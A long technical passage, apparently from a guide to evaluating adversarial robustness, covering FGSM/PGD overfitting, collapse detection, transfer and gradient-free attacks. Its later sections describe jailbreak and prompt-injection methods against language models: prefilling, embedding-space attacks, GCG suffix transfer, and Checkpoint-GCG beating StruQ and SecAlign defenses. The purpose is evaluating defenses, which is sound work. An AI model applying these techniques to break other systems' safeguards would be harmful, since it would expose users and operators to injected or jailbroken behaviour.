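At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran PGD-5 from one starting point on a single batch of training images, and they stopped training if accuracy suddenly fell. For FGSM with a zero start, stopping early raised final accuracy under PGD-50 from 0.00% to 38.86% compared with a full run, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.18% to 71.14%. For FGSM with steps of 16/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.00% to 40.38% and clean accuracy fell from 86.05% to 70.93%.

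Clean accuracy probably suffered because training ended too soon. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, declines toward zero in the later epochs of these runs, when networks usually gain much of their accuracy. The stopped runs used only about two-thirds of the full training time. FGSM with a random start did better on both measures without early stopping, so early stopping can salvage a failing run but doesn't replace a better training method.

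Catastrophic overfitting suddenly lowers accuracy on attacked training images as well as new ones, so Wong and colleagues could check for it on training images. Detecting a slower decline requires held-out images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, using "overfitting" in its usual sense. Measuring PGD accuracy on both training and held-out images can distinguish the two problems, because only catastrophic overfitting lowers accuracy on the training images.

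Developers usually address robust overfitting with checkpoint selection. They save the weights after every epoch and keep those with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 images were enough. The weights chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best weights of the run.

Checkpoint selection can also change which training method looks best. TRADES, an alternative to standard PGD training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, but that figure depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped standard PGD training early too, it reached 57.7% with the same kind of network and attack.

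### Switching to a stronger attack

Stopping early is a poor solution if nearly every run collapses. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks using FGSM with random starts, planning 100 epochs for each of 25 random seeds. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. Runs that ended before the learning rate dropped at epoch 50 had poor accuracy because they were too short.

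Li and colleagues then measured accuracy in shorter runs every 10 batches instead of once per epoch. One run that had seemed successful had also collapsed, but it recovered within a few batches. An evaluator checking only at the end of each epoch would have missed the collapse. They concluded that random starts help mainly by sometimes letting FGSM find a useful direction again after a collapse.

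To test this explanation, they removed the random start and trained with PGD for a few batches whenever validation accuracy dropped. The model collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. Restoring the random start made collapses much rarer, so it helps prevent them as well as helping the model recover.

Their final method combines both measures. Every 20 batches, the program runs PGD on one randomly chosen validation batch. If accuracy has fallen more than 10 points since the previous reading, it trains with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches and then returns to FGSM.

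| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, 30 epochs | 46.14% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, switching to PGD after a drop | 48.43% | 28 minutes |
| The same for 70 epochs, then PGD only | 53.09% | 41 minutes |
| PGD throughout | 51.74% | 166 minutes |

Comparing each reading only with the previous one can cause false alarms and miss a gradual collapse. If each validation batch has 128 images and true accuracy stays at 45%, chance alone will produce a drop of more than 10 points in about 5% of checks, or roughly once per epoch. These false alarms only add some computation. Missing a gradual collapse is more serious, and accuracy could fall by nine points at every check without triggering the switch. The right threshold also depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues reduced it to 5 points for CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower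 to begin with.

Because the repair consists of PGD training, high PGD accuracy afterwards could mean that the model has learned to resist only PGD. Li and colleagues therefore tested a model immediately after it recovered. Its accuracy was 40.22% under PGD-10, 39.41% under PGD-50 with ten restarts, and 41.05% and 38.68% under two attacks that search differently. These similar accuracies suggest that the recovery was real, although all four attacks follow the model's gradients and could fail for the same reason.

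### A collapse batch by batch

Pan recorded a collapse during FGSM training on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 1,000 held out for validation. Validation accuracy under PGD-10, logged once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch and did not recover. In a repeat run that saved the weights every 25 batches, the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

The training loss did not reveal the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the network's recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the loss under the training attack stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD-10.

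A PGD check with too few steps can miss a collapse. PGD-3 put the collapsed network's accuracy at 86%, which would have suggested that robustness was improving. Wong and colleagues' PGD-5 check detected the collapses in their runs, but the number of steps that works for one network may be too small for another.

The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy helps confirm a collapse but not predict one, since Pan found 15-point gaps in healthy runs too. Statistics computed from once-per-epoch logs, such as growing variance, predicted only 3 of 11 collapses.

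The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD provided an earlier warning. In three runs, it declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. An epoch has about 383 batches, so a program that computes the cosine once per epoch can miss the whole decline. In *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a measure of gradient alignment that takes almost no extra computation began to drop only about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

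The variance of the cosine also grew by a factor of 150 to 280 over the last 3,000 batches (nearly eight epochs) before the collapse. This increase might give earlier warning, but Pan observed it in only two runs, both of which collapsed, so it is unclear how often healthy runs would show the same increase.

Of the images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. On these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. When Pan grouped the images by the size of the lead, no group, including the one with the smallest leads, gave an earlier warning than the overall average.

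### Resetting to averaged weights

Many training programs already keep an exponential moving average of the weights. After each batch, the program updates the average w̄ using the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The last 75 batches account for about 4% of this average, so a sudden collapse barely changes it at first. In Pan's run, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Before testing averaged weights, evaluators have to recompute the statistics stored in the network's normalization layers. Without this, the averaged model scored no better than chance in Pan's tests, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a collapse.

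The average eventually deteriorates too if training continues. Pan examined published training logs of 11 collapses on CIFAR-10. In four, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, and in the other seven it had not collapsed by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine cases, once after only one epoch.

Pan's repair is to replace the current weights with the average when validation accuracy drops. Let pₜ be the validation accuracy under PGD-10 after epoch t. The program computes how far the model has fallen below its best result so far:

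gₜ = max(p₁, …, pₜ) − pₜ

The program resets the weights if gₜ exceeds a threshold θ, at least three epochs have passed since the last reset, and it has reset them fewer than five times. Without the waiting period, the program might reset after every epoch, because the averaged weights usually score below the earlier best. The limit of five stops it from repeatedly returning to an average that is itself getting worse.

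Pan set θ to 8 points. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points below its best, and in every collapse the first abnormal epoch brought a drop of at least 9.6 points. Other thresholds gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Threshold | AutoAttack accuracy at the end of each run |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
| 5 points | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
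| 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| 10 points | 7.94% |
| 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |

Two runs with the same seed were identical through epoch 18, but one ended at 7.94% and the other reached 50.61%. With a threshold of 8 points, the program detected the first abnormal epoch, but with a threshold of 10, it reset the weights one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average. A threshold of 3 caused between two and five unnecessary resets per run but barely reduced accuracy. On 1,000 validation images, the largest healthy dip and the smallest collapse differ by only 31 images, and this gap could easily be different for another network. A developer without comparable records would do better to set the threshold too low than too high.

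The paired runs are good evidence that a timely reset can save a model. In another control, Pan reset the same seed at epoch 18 without looking at validation accuracy, and the model finished at 49.99%. The reset therefore repaired the model, and the PGD check only determined when to reset.

The evidence that the rule prevents collapse in general is much weaker. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none of four collapsed with it. But the program reset the weights in only one of the four runs with the rule (the paper says three times in one place and four in another). Another seed collapsed without the rule and did not collapse with it, but the rule cannot explain that difference because no reset took place. Pan notes that merely adding measurements within an epoch can change which seeds collapse.

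If half of all runs collapse by chance, four in a row will survive one time in 16 without intervention. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The main experiments also included four runs on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet, but the rule never triggered a reset in them, so they don't show whether it would work on those datasets.

The method also needs a robust average to return to. In the successful runs, the training loss included terms that penalized differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan argues that these terms keep the average robust. With ordinary FGSM training, the method reached only 38.34%. Without the limit on resets, it triggered 68 in 100 epochs. Switching to PGD, as Li and colleagues did, may suit such runs better, because it replaces the attack that has stopped working and doesn't rely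 on a robust average.

### Collapses that the validation check missed

PGD-10 on validation images did not reveal the collapse of two of Pan's models. One had 43.2% PGD-10 accuracy, which is normal for a sound model, but only 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its cosine of 0.055 did indicate the collapse. Pan suggests selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 validation accuracy multiplied by the cosine. This model would then score 2.4%, while a model with 44% accuracy and a cosine of 0.82 would score 36%.

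The cosine did not show that the other model lacked robustness. The model's validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2%, and its cosine stayed at 0.854 until the end of training. But on test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution and that no statistic computed on validation data could have revealed the problem.

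That conclusion may be too strong. The 59.2% and 25.6% figures come from different attacks as well as different images, so PGD-10 may have been too weak, just as PGD-3 was in the earlier run. If the training attack and PGD-10 were both following the same useless gradient, their directions would agree and the cosine would look normal. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would help distinguish the two explanations. Clean accuracy on test images was also suspiciously high at 92.6%, about 12 points above any of the sound runs.

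Checkpoint selection makes such mistakes more likely, because picking the highest of 100 validation scores favors any checkpoint on which PGD-10 happens to fail. Pan and Yao selected checkpoints this way in their benchmark. For ELLE, a single-step method, the accuracy of the three chosen models had a standard deviation of 3.46 points under PGD-10 but 25.27 points under AutoAttack. A developer who has used PGD-10 to steer training or choose the weights has to use a different and stronger attack for the final test.

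### Choosing a check for language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model for safety also have to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. Strong attacks on text are too slow to run at every checkpoint. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) combined six attacks, including GCG and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. They tried 727 prompts for each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked. This took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 data-center processor. At that rate, testing one checkpoint on 300 requests would take about six days.

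They compared the ensemble with three much cheaper attacks:

- **Direct prompting** sends the harmful request unchanged and takes about one second.
- **Prefilling** supplies the opening words of a compliant reply, which the model then continues. It also takes about one second.
- **An embedding-space attack** takes about five seconds.

The embedding-space attack is the closest equivalent of PGD on images. Theory gives some reason to expect results in embedding space to carry over to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on its actual input. But some developers already train with embedding-space attacks, and checking their models with the same attack would repeat the mistake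 of testing an FGSM-trained classifier with FGSM.

Sudden collapse may be less common in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports FGSM experiments on pretrained image models that updated only small parts of the network. Training stayed stable at perturbation limits below 16/255 or 24/255, depending on which parts were updated, while a network trained from scratch collapsed at 8/255. Language models also start from pretrained weights, but their training attacks are different, so developers can't assume the same stability.

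The choice of held-out prompts matters as much as the choice of attack. If the held-out requests are close variants of the training requests, a model can pass by refusing familiar topics, so it is safer to hold out whole topics. The set should also include harmless requests, which serve the same purpose as clean images. Without them, a model that refuses everything would look robust because its ASR is zero.

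The check also needs enough prompts. If direct prompting succeeds on 1% of prompts, a test with 50 prompts has a 61% chance of finding no successes. With 300 prompts, the chance is 5%. Beyer and colleagues saw this effect. Direct prompting ranked models poorly with fewer than 50 prompts, but better than the other low-compute attacks with 50 or more. They expect the required number to grow as models become more robust.

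Developers should use the same judge, sampling settings and number of attempts at every checkpoint. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that use languages with little training data. Their mean attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% when a keyword rule judged the replies and 2.7% when a language model did. Sending each unaltered request 100 times produced an ASR of 100% by the keyword rule and 50% by the language-model judge. A keyword rule can mislead even when it is the same at every checkpoint, because safety training can change the phrases a model uses to refuse. The measured ASR could then change even if the model gives harmful help just as often.

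### How well cheap attacks predict expensive ones

Beyer and colleagues tested 33 small open models on 300 harmful requests. Across model families, direct prompting ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full ensemble, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. The other two low-compute attacks had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 with the ensemble. Direct prompting and the ensemble also agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs of models.

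The success rate of direct prompting is a poor measure of the actual risk. It was usually below 5%, except for models that the ensemble could break on almost every request. Several variants of one Llama 3 model had direct success rates close to zero, and the linear correlation between direct and ensemble success rates across the variants was only 0.62. Prefilling and embedding-space attacks gave better linear predictions of the ensemble's success rate. Direct prompting can therefore help a developer choose between two checkpoints, but a result near zero does not mean that either one is safe.

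The experiment most relevant to monitoring training compared checkpoints of a single model. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 for between 1 and 300 steps with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal activity leading to harmful replies. The ASR of all three low-compute attacks generally rose and fell with the ensemble's, and direct prompting again gave the best ranking of the checkpoints. There was no sign of the split that appears between FGSM and PGD during a collapse, but there was little reason to expect one, because circuit-breaker training does not train the model against any of the three attacks.

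In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) reduced the number of prompts needed in a different way. They compared a new model's replies with those of models they had already evaluated, assuming that models with similar replies have similar weaknesses. Using 50 prompts instead of 2,622, they identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, on a scale where random guessing would give about 0.25. The comparison with other models helped most with five prompts or fewer. With 50 prompts, the new model's own results had 84% of the weight in the prediction.

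Helm and colleagues also found that ASRs from a keyword rule and from a language-model judge correlated at 0.86 across models, so comparisons between models may be more stable than the rates themselves. But their method predicts success on a fixed list of prompts. A model that has learned to refuse everything resembling that list would have a low predicted ASR even if an attack that searches for new prompts could break it.

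Even if the results of a low-compute attack correlate highly with those of a stronger attack across many models, they can be misleading for a particular model. FGSM accuracy could predict PGD accuracy well across a hundred sound classifiers and still be completely wrong for one that has collapsed. A few of the models in the study by Beyer and colleagues had been trained against embedding-space attacks, and the overall correlation could be high even if the low-compute attack gave misleading results for those models.

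Developers can guard against this by occasionally running the expensive ensemble. With 30 requests, it takes about 14 hours per checkpoint, which is feasible for the checkpoint that performs best against the cheap attacks and for an early one as a baseline. If ASR has fallen between the two checkpoints under the cheap attacks but not under the ensemble, the model has probably learned to resist only the cheap attacks.

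## Testing with transferred and gradient-free attacks

FGSM and PGD can fail if the defended model's gradients are useless, so evaluators also use attacks that don't need those gradients. A transfer attack computes an altered image on another model, the source, and tests it on the defended model. A gradient-free attack sends the defended model many altered images and uses only the scores it returns.

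Transferred and gradient-free attacks are both black-box attacks, so if either one breaks images that survived a white-box attack under the same threat model, the white-box attack has failed. If neither does, the result is less informative, because a black-box attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

### Transferred attacks on single-step-trained networks

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on adversarial examples made with a single step toward the least likely class. They expected it to withstand black-box attackers because the multi-step attacks that broke it rarely transferred between models. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by computing single-step changes of up to 16/256 on several networks and applying them to the others.

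| Network under attack | Error on clean images | Error under white-box single step | Error under single step transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The white-box attack does far more damage than the transferred attack on the ordinary network, as expected, but the transferred attack does more on the adversarially trained networks. For Inception ResNet v2, the white-box step adds 1.6 points to the error rate and the transferred step adds 11.2.

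Tramèr and colleagues attribute the reversal to what they call a degenerate solution, in which the training loss is low only because the single step lands on harmless points while much worse ones remain elsewhere in the box. They found that the single step achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step directions fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients grew in average size from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in unhelpful directions.

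The adversarially trained network was also a poor source of attacks on other models. Changes computed on it gave an error rate of 36.4% on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for changes computed on Inception v4. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself. If the network had only learned to recognize its training attack, the changes should still have worked on a network that was not trained on them.

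Tramèr and colleagues also designed a white-box attack that needs only one gradient but computes it away from the original image:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

With α set to half of ε, each pixel value first moves up or down by 8/256 at random, then moves another 8/256 in the direction given by the gradient at the new point. If the two directions are unrelated, they cancel for about half the pixel values, so the attack uses less of its allowance than FGSM does. Even so, the version that steps toward the least likely class raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random start reached only 58.3%, so near the original images a random direction was more useful to the attacker than the network's gradient.

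Training on this randomized attack did not solve the problem. A small MNIST network trained this way was more than 90% accurate under the same attack but 18.0% under PGD-20. *Fast Is Better Than Free* later made random starts work much better, but *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that fast FGSM training still often produced models with obscured gradients and no robustness to gradient-free attacks.

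*Ensemble Adversarial Training* takes some of the adversarial examples used in training from other, fixed networks, so the model being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. For Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the worst error under a range of transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. The network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defenses. But white-box iterative attacks and the randomized single-step attack still broke the ensemble-trained networks about as often as before.

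### Why a failed transfer proves little

The winner of the same competition used a neural network to clean each image before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet when they transferred attacks from the undefended classifier, with changes of up to 2/255. When they ran PGD on the cleaner and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The source model had no cleaner, so the transferred attacks weren't designed to get past one. A model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy under a transfer attack, depending on how closely the source model resembles it.

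Developers nevertheless cite failed transfer attacks as evidence against gradient masking. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, trained networks on changes that push the internal features of a batch of images away from those of the clean batch, without using labels. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, attacked such a network, and one trained by their own method, with adversarial images made on other models. The feature-scattering network kept 79.5% to 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. White-box attacks did more damage to both networks. Naseer and colleagues took the high accuracy under transfer as a sign that the networks had avoided the degenerate solution.

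Their own white-box results show why this inference is weak. The feature-scattering network had 68.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 60.6% under a 100-step attack with a different loss function, so PGD must have missed errors on at least 8% of the images. The transfer test did not reveal this because the transferred attacks were weaker than either white-box attack.

A good source model is as similar as possible to the defended model without sharing its defective gradients. For adversarially trained classifiers, this usually means using two sources with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and one trained with PGD. Attacks from the PGD-trained source can be much more effective. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, PGD examples from an ordinarily trained source reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 89.0%, while those from an adversarially trained source reduced it to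 80.0%. Boenisch and colleagues similarly found that examples transferred better among networks trained with differential privacy than between private and ordinary networks.

The strongest white-box attack does not always transfer best. Tramèr and colleagues found that plain FGSM transferred best, while iterative attacks and the randomized single step transferred less well, probably because they fit the source model too closely. They also found no benefit from attacking three source models at once. An evaluator can instead try several attacks from several sources and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. As a control, the evaluator should confirm that the same examples fool an undefended model other than the source.

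### Searching without gradients

Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem of choosing a source because they search on the defended model itself. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, works by random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and raise or lower each color channel of each stripe by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε at random for each color channel.
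3. Query the model. If the correct class's lead over the runner-up has shrunk, keep the new square. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

On a CIFAR-10 image, squares that start at 5% of the area are initially 7 pixels wide. With a budget of 10,000 queries, they shrink to 5 pixels after 10 queries and to a single pixel after 2,000. The search builds on each success, unlike random sampling, which starts over with every guess. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack took an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional filters, which look at small patches of the image and respond most when a whole patch changes.

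The attack was tested on three MNIST networks whose robustness PGD was known to overestimate. One was a PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, tested with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change to the image instead of the per-pixel limit used in training. The other two came from defenses that constrain a network's logits.

| Network and limit | Accuracy under PGD, one start | Accuracy under PGD, many starts | Accuracy under Square Attack, one run |
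|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, Euclidean length 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 starts) | 16.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, Euclidean length 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 starts) | 2.4% |
| Clean logit pairing, 0.3 per pixel | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 starts) | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, 0.3 per pixel | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 starts) | 2.6% |

Some gradient-free attacks would not have exposed these networks. SignHunter, for example, left the first network with 95.9% accuracy at a length of 2.0, higher than under PGD, because SignHunter tried only a restricted set of points within the limit.

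Uesato and colleagues estimate a gradient from queries instead, using a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Let m(x) be the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and let c be a small distance. The attack draws n random vectors v, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and queries the model on both sides of the current image along each one. It then averages the results:

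g = average over i of [ m(x + c·vᵢ) − m(x − c·vᵢ) ] / (2c) · vᵢ

The attack takes a step against g to reduce the lead, clips the result to the allowed box, and starts again with new vectors.

The true gradient is the slope at a single point, whereas this estimate compares two points some distance apart. Suppose the lead is 3 at and near the image, but drops to 1 at a distance of 0.3 in one direction only. The gradient at the image is zero. With c = 0.05, both queries return 3, so the estimate is also zero. With c = 0.3, the estimate is (1 − 3)/0.6, or about −3.3, which correctly indicates that the lead falls in that direction. An evaluator who makes c too small therefore uses many queries just to reproduce the masked gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that masking can defeat attacks of this type, which is a reason to run Square Attack as well.

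Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on two defenses and got much lower accuracy than transferred attacks had. On an ImageNet defense that compresses images before classifying them, accuracy was 15% under transferred attacks and 0% under SPSA. On PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defense that adjusts each image to look more like the training data, accuracy fell from 75% to about 10%. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA was weaker than PGD, as it should be on a sound model. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

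Query budgets vary widely. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) give Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, 5,000 queries per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times with 20,000 queries each, or up to a million per image, on one robust MNIST network to reach 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used SPSA with 8,192 samples in each of 40 steps, or at least 327,680 queries per image.

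For a quick check on a suspicious model, a few thousand queries may be enough, since one clear success shows that PGD missed an adversarial example. An evaluator who wants to cite a failed black-box attack as evidence of robustness needs to use enough queries that accuracy stops falling.

### Matching the test to language models

For the developer of a fine-tuned language model, the undefended model it was made from is an unusually good source of transferred attacks. The two models share an architecture and usually a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and many of their weights are nearly the same. The developer can optimize a GCG suffix on the undefended model, confirm that it works there, and apply it unchanged to the defended one. The developer can then run GCG directly on the defended model, with the same number of steps and the same judge, and compare the ASRs. If the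 transferred suffixes have the higher ASR, the direct search missed attacks that work.

A gradient-free attack is a less distinctive test for text than for images, because GCG uses gradients only to choose which candidates to try. A developer could choose the candidates at random instead and keep everything else the same. If the ASR does not fall, the gradients were not helping the attack. That alone would not prove masking, because the gradients might not help against the undefended model either, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison there.

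Low ASRs on both sides are hard to interpret because suffixes transfer unevenly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, reported success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4 for suffixes optimized on two small Vicuna models, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested transfer among 13 open models, subtracting the success rate without a suffix and using a language-model judge instead of matching phrases. Suffixes from the same kinds of source had no effect on Llama 2 7B or two other models trained on human preferences, and suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The paper reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

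These failures are weaker evidence about the targets than they seem. When Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes directly on Llama 2 13B, the success rate rose by only 4 points on average. Suffixes that barely work on the model they were optimized on are unlikely to work on others. Transfer from such a source cannot show whether the models were robust to GCG or GCG searched badly.

Newer studies find that transfer depends heavily on how closely two models are related. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measured transfer only in cases where the attack had worked on the source model, Qwen3-4B. The success rate was roughly 25–36% on most other Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tokenizer is probably one obstacle, because another model may split the same suffix into different tokens. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or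 Priors* (2026) found that on average 49% of one model's vocabulary existed in another's. Suffixes from a gradient-free attack survived re-tokenization slightly better when they were optimized on several models at once (84.0% consistency) than on a single model (81.1%).

Suffixes may fail to transfer even between models that share a base model. *RouteHijack* (2026) attacks mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A suffix optimized on Mixtral raised the ASR on a version with further preference training from 23.9% to 41.7%. In *Snare* (2026), by contrast, suffixes that worked well on three base models had a zero success rate after the models were fine-tuned with a defense against suffix attacks. The defense may have removed the weakness, or it may only have changed which suffixes work.

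The way developers choose suffixes can also make transfer look worse than it is. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested whether suffixes optimized for one request worked on others. Suffixes with a low final loss, which a developer would normally keep, succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those whose optimization had apparently failed. This result is for transfer between requests and may not hold for transfer between models, but trying suffixes from several stages of the search takes little extra effort.

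### Starting from earlier checkpoints

A suffix that fails on the defended model may still be close to one that works. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an attack called Checkpoint-GCG. The attack starts with an early checkpoint from the defense's fine-tuning, when the model is still easy to attack, and runs GCG until a suffix succeeds or the search stalls. The best suffix becomes the starting point for the next checkpoint, and this repeats until the attack reaches the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, so each search should start near a suffix that works. Standard GCG starts on the finished model with 20 exclamation marks as the suffix.

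Yang and colleagues tested two defenses against prompt injection on three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. StruQ marks the boundary between the user's instructions and outside data, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign pursues the same goal with preference training. The injected instruction asked the model to print a certain word, and an attack succeeded if the reply began with it, so the experiments did not depend on a fallible judge. Checkpoint-GCG reached ASRs of up to 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign, with 50 prompts per condition. Standard GCG reached 6% on Llama 3 with SecAlign in 500 steps, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used improved its results only slightly. Further tests started from the same defended Llama 3 model:

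| Test | Standard GCG, same number of steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each of 20 varied injected instructions | 15% | 80% |
| One suffix, applied to 198 new prompts | 0% | 75.3% |
| The same suffix, transferred to Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 63.9% |

Meta-SecAlign-8B is a separately released model that uses newer versions of both Llama and the defense. Suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models had no success on it, consistent with other evidence that attacks rarely transfer between model families. Standard GCG suffixes from a Llama source model also had a 0% success rate, but Checkpoint-GCG suffixes from the same source succeeded 63.9% of the time. A developer who had tried only the standard suffixes would have blamed the failure on differences between the models, when the problem was the search on the source model.

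Checkpoint-GCG uses the finished model's gradients in its last stage, where they work well enough. But following them from the usual starting point does not lead to the adversarial suffixes that exist. The randomized single-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in image classifiers by taking a random step before computing the gradient.

Outside attackers rarely have a developer's checkpoints, but anyone could send a suffix found with them, since it is ordinary text. Attackers may not need the checkpoints if both the undefended and the defended weights are public, because they can average the two in different proportions to create intermediate models. With 51 such models, Yang and colleagues reached an ASR of 90% on SecAlign, but they tested only 20 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%.

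The method uses the checkpoints from fine-tuning, so it suits defenses made that way but not filters outside the model. Yang and colleagues also suggest adding the suffixes the method finds to the training data. A developer who does this needs a different attack for the final test.

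## Testing with a fixed ensemble of attacks (AutoAttack)

PGD, transferred attacks and gradient-free attacks all leave choices to the evaluator, such as the step size, the loss to maximize and the number of queries. A bad choice can make a weak model look robust, and developers who test their own defenses have little reason to try other settings once the score is high. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every classifier:

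| Attack | Goal | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Raise the usual training loss as far as the limit allows | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, difference-of-logits-ratio loss | Make a chosen wrong class overtake the correct one | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes |
| FAB | Find the smallest change that causes an error | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Shrink the correct class's lead by random search, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

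### Auto-PGD's step-size rule

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, but long steps can jump over peaks in the loss, and with short steps the search tends to settle on the first peak it reaches. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box of allowed perturbations, and shortens them when the search stalls.

In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

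- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point it has found. At ε = 8/255, the first steps are 16/255 long, and four halvings reduce them to 1/255. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a 1,000-step run explores the whole box for longer before narrowing. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search from reversing direction too easily.

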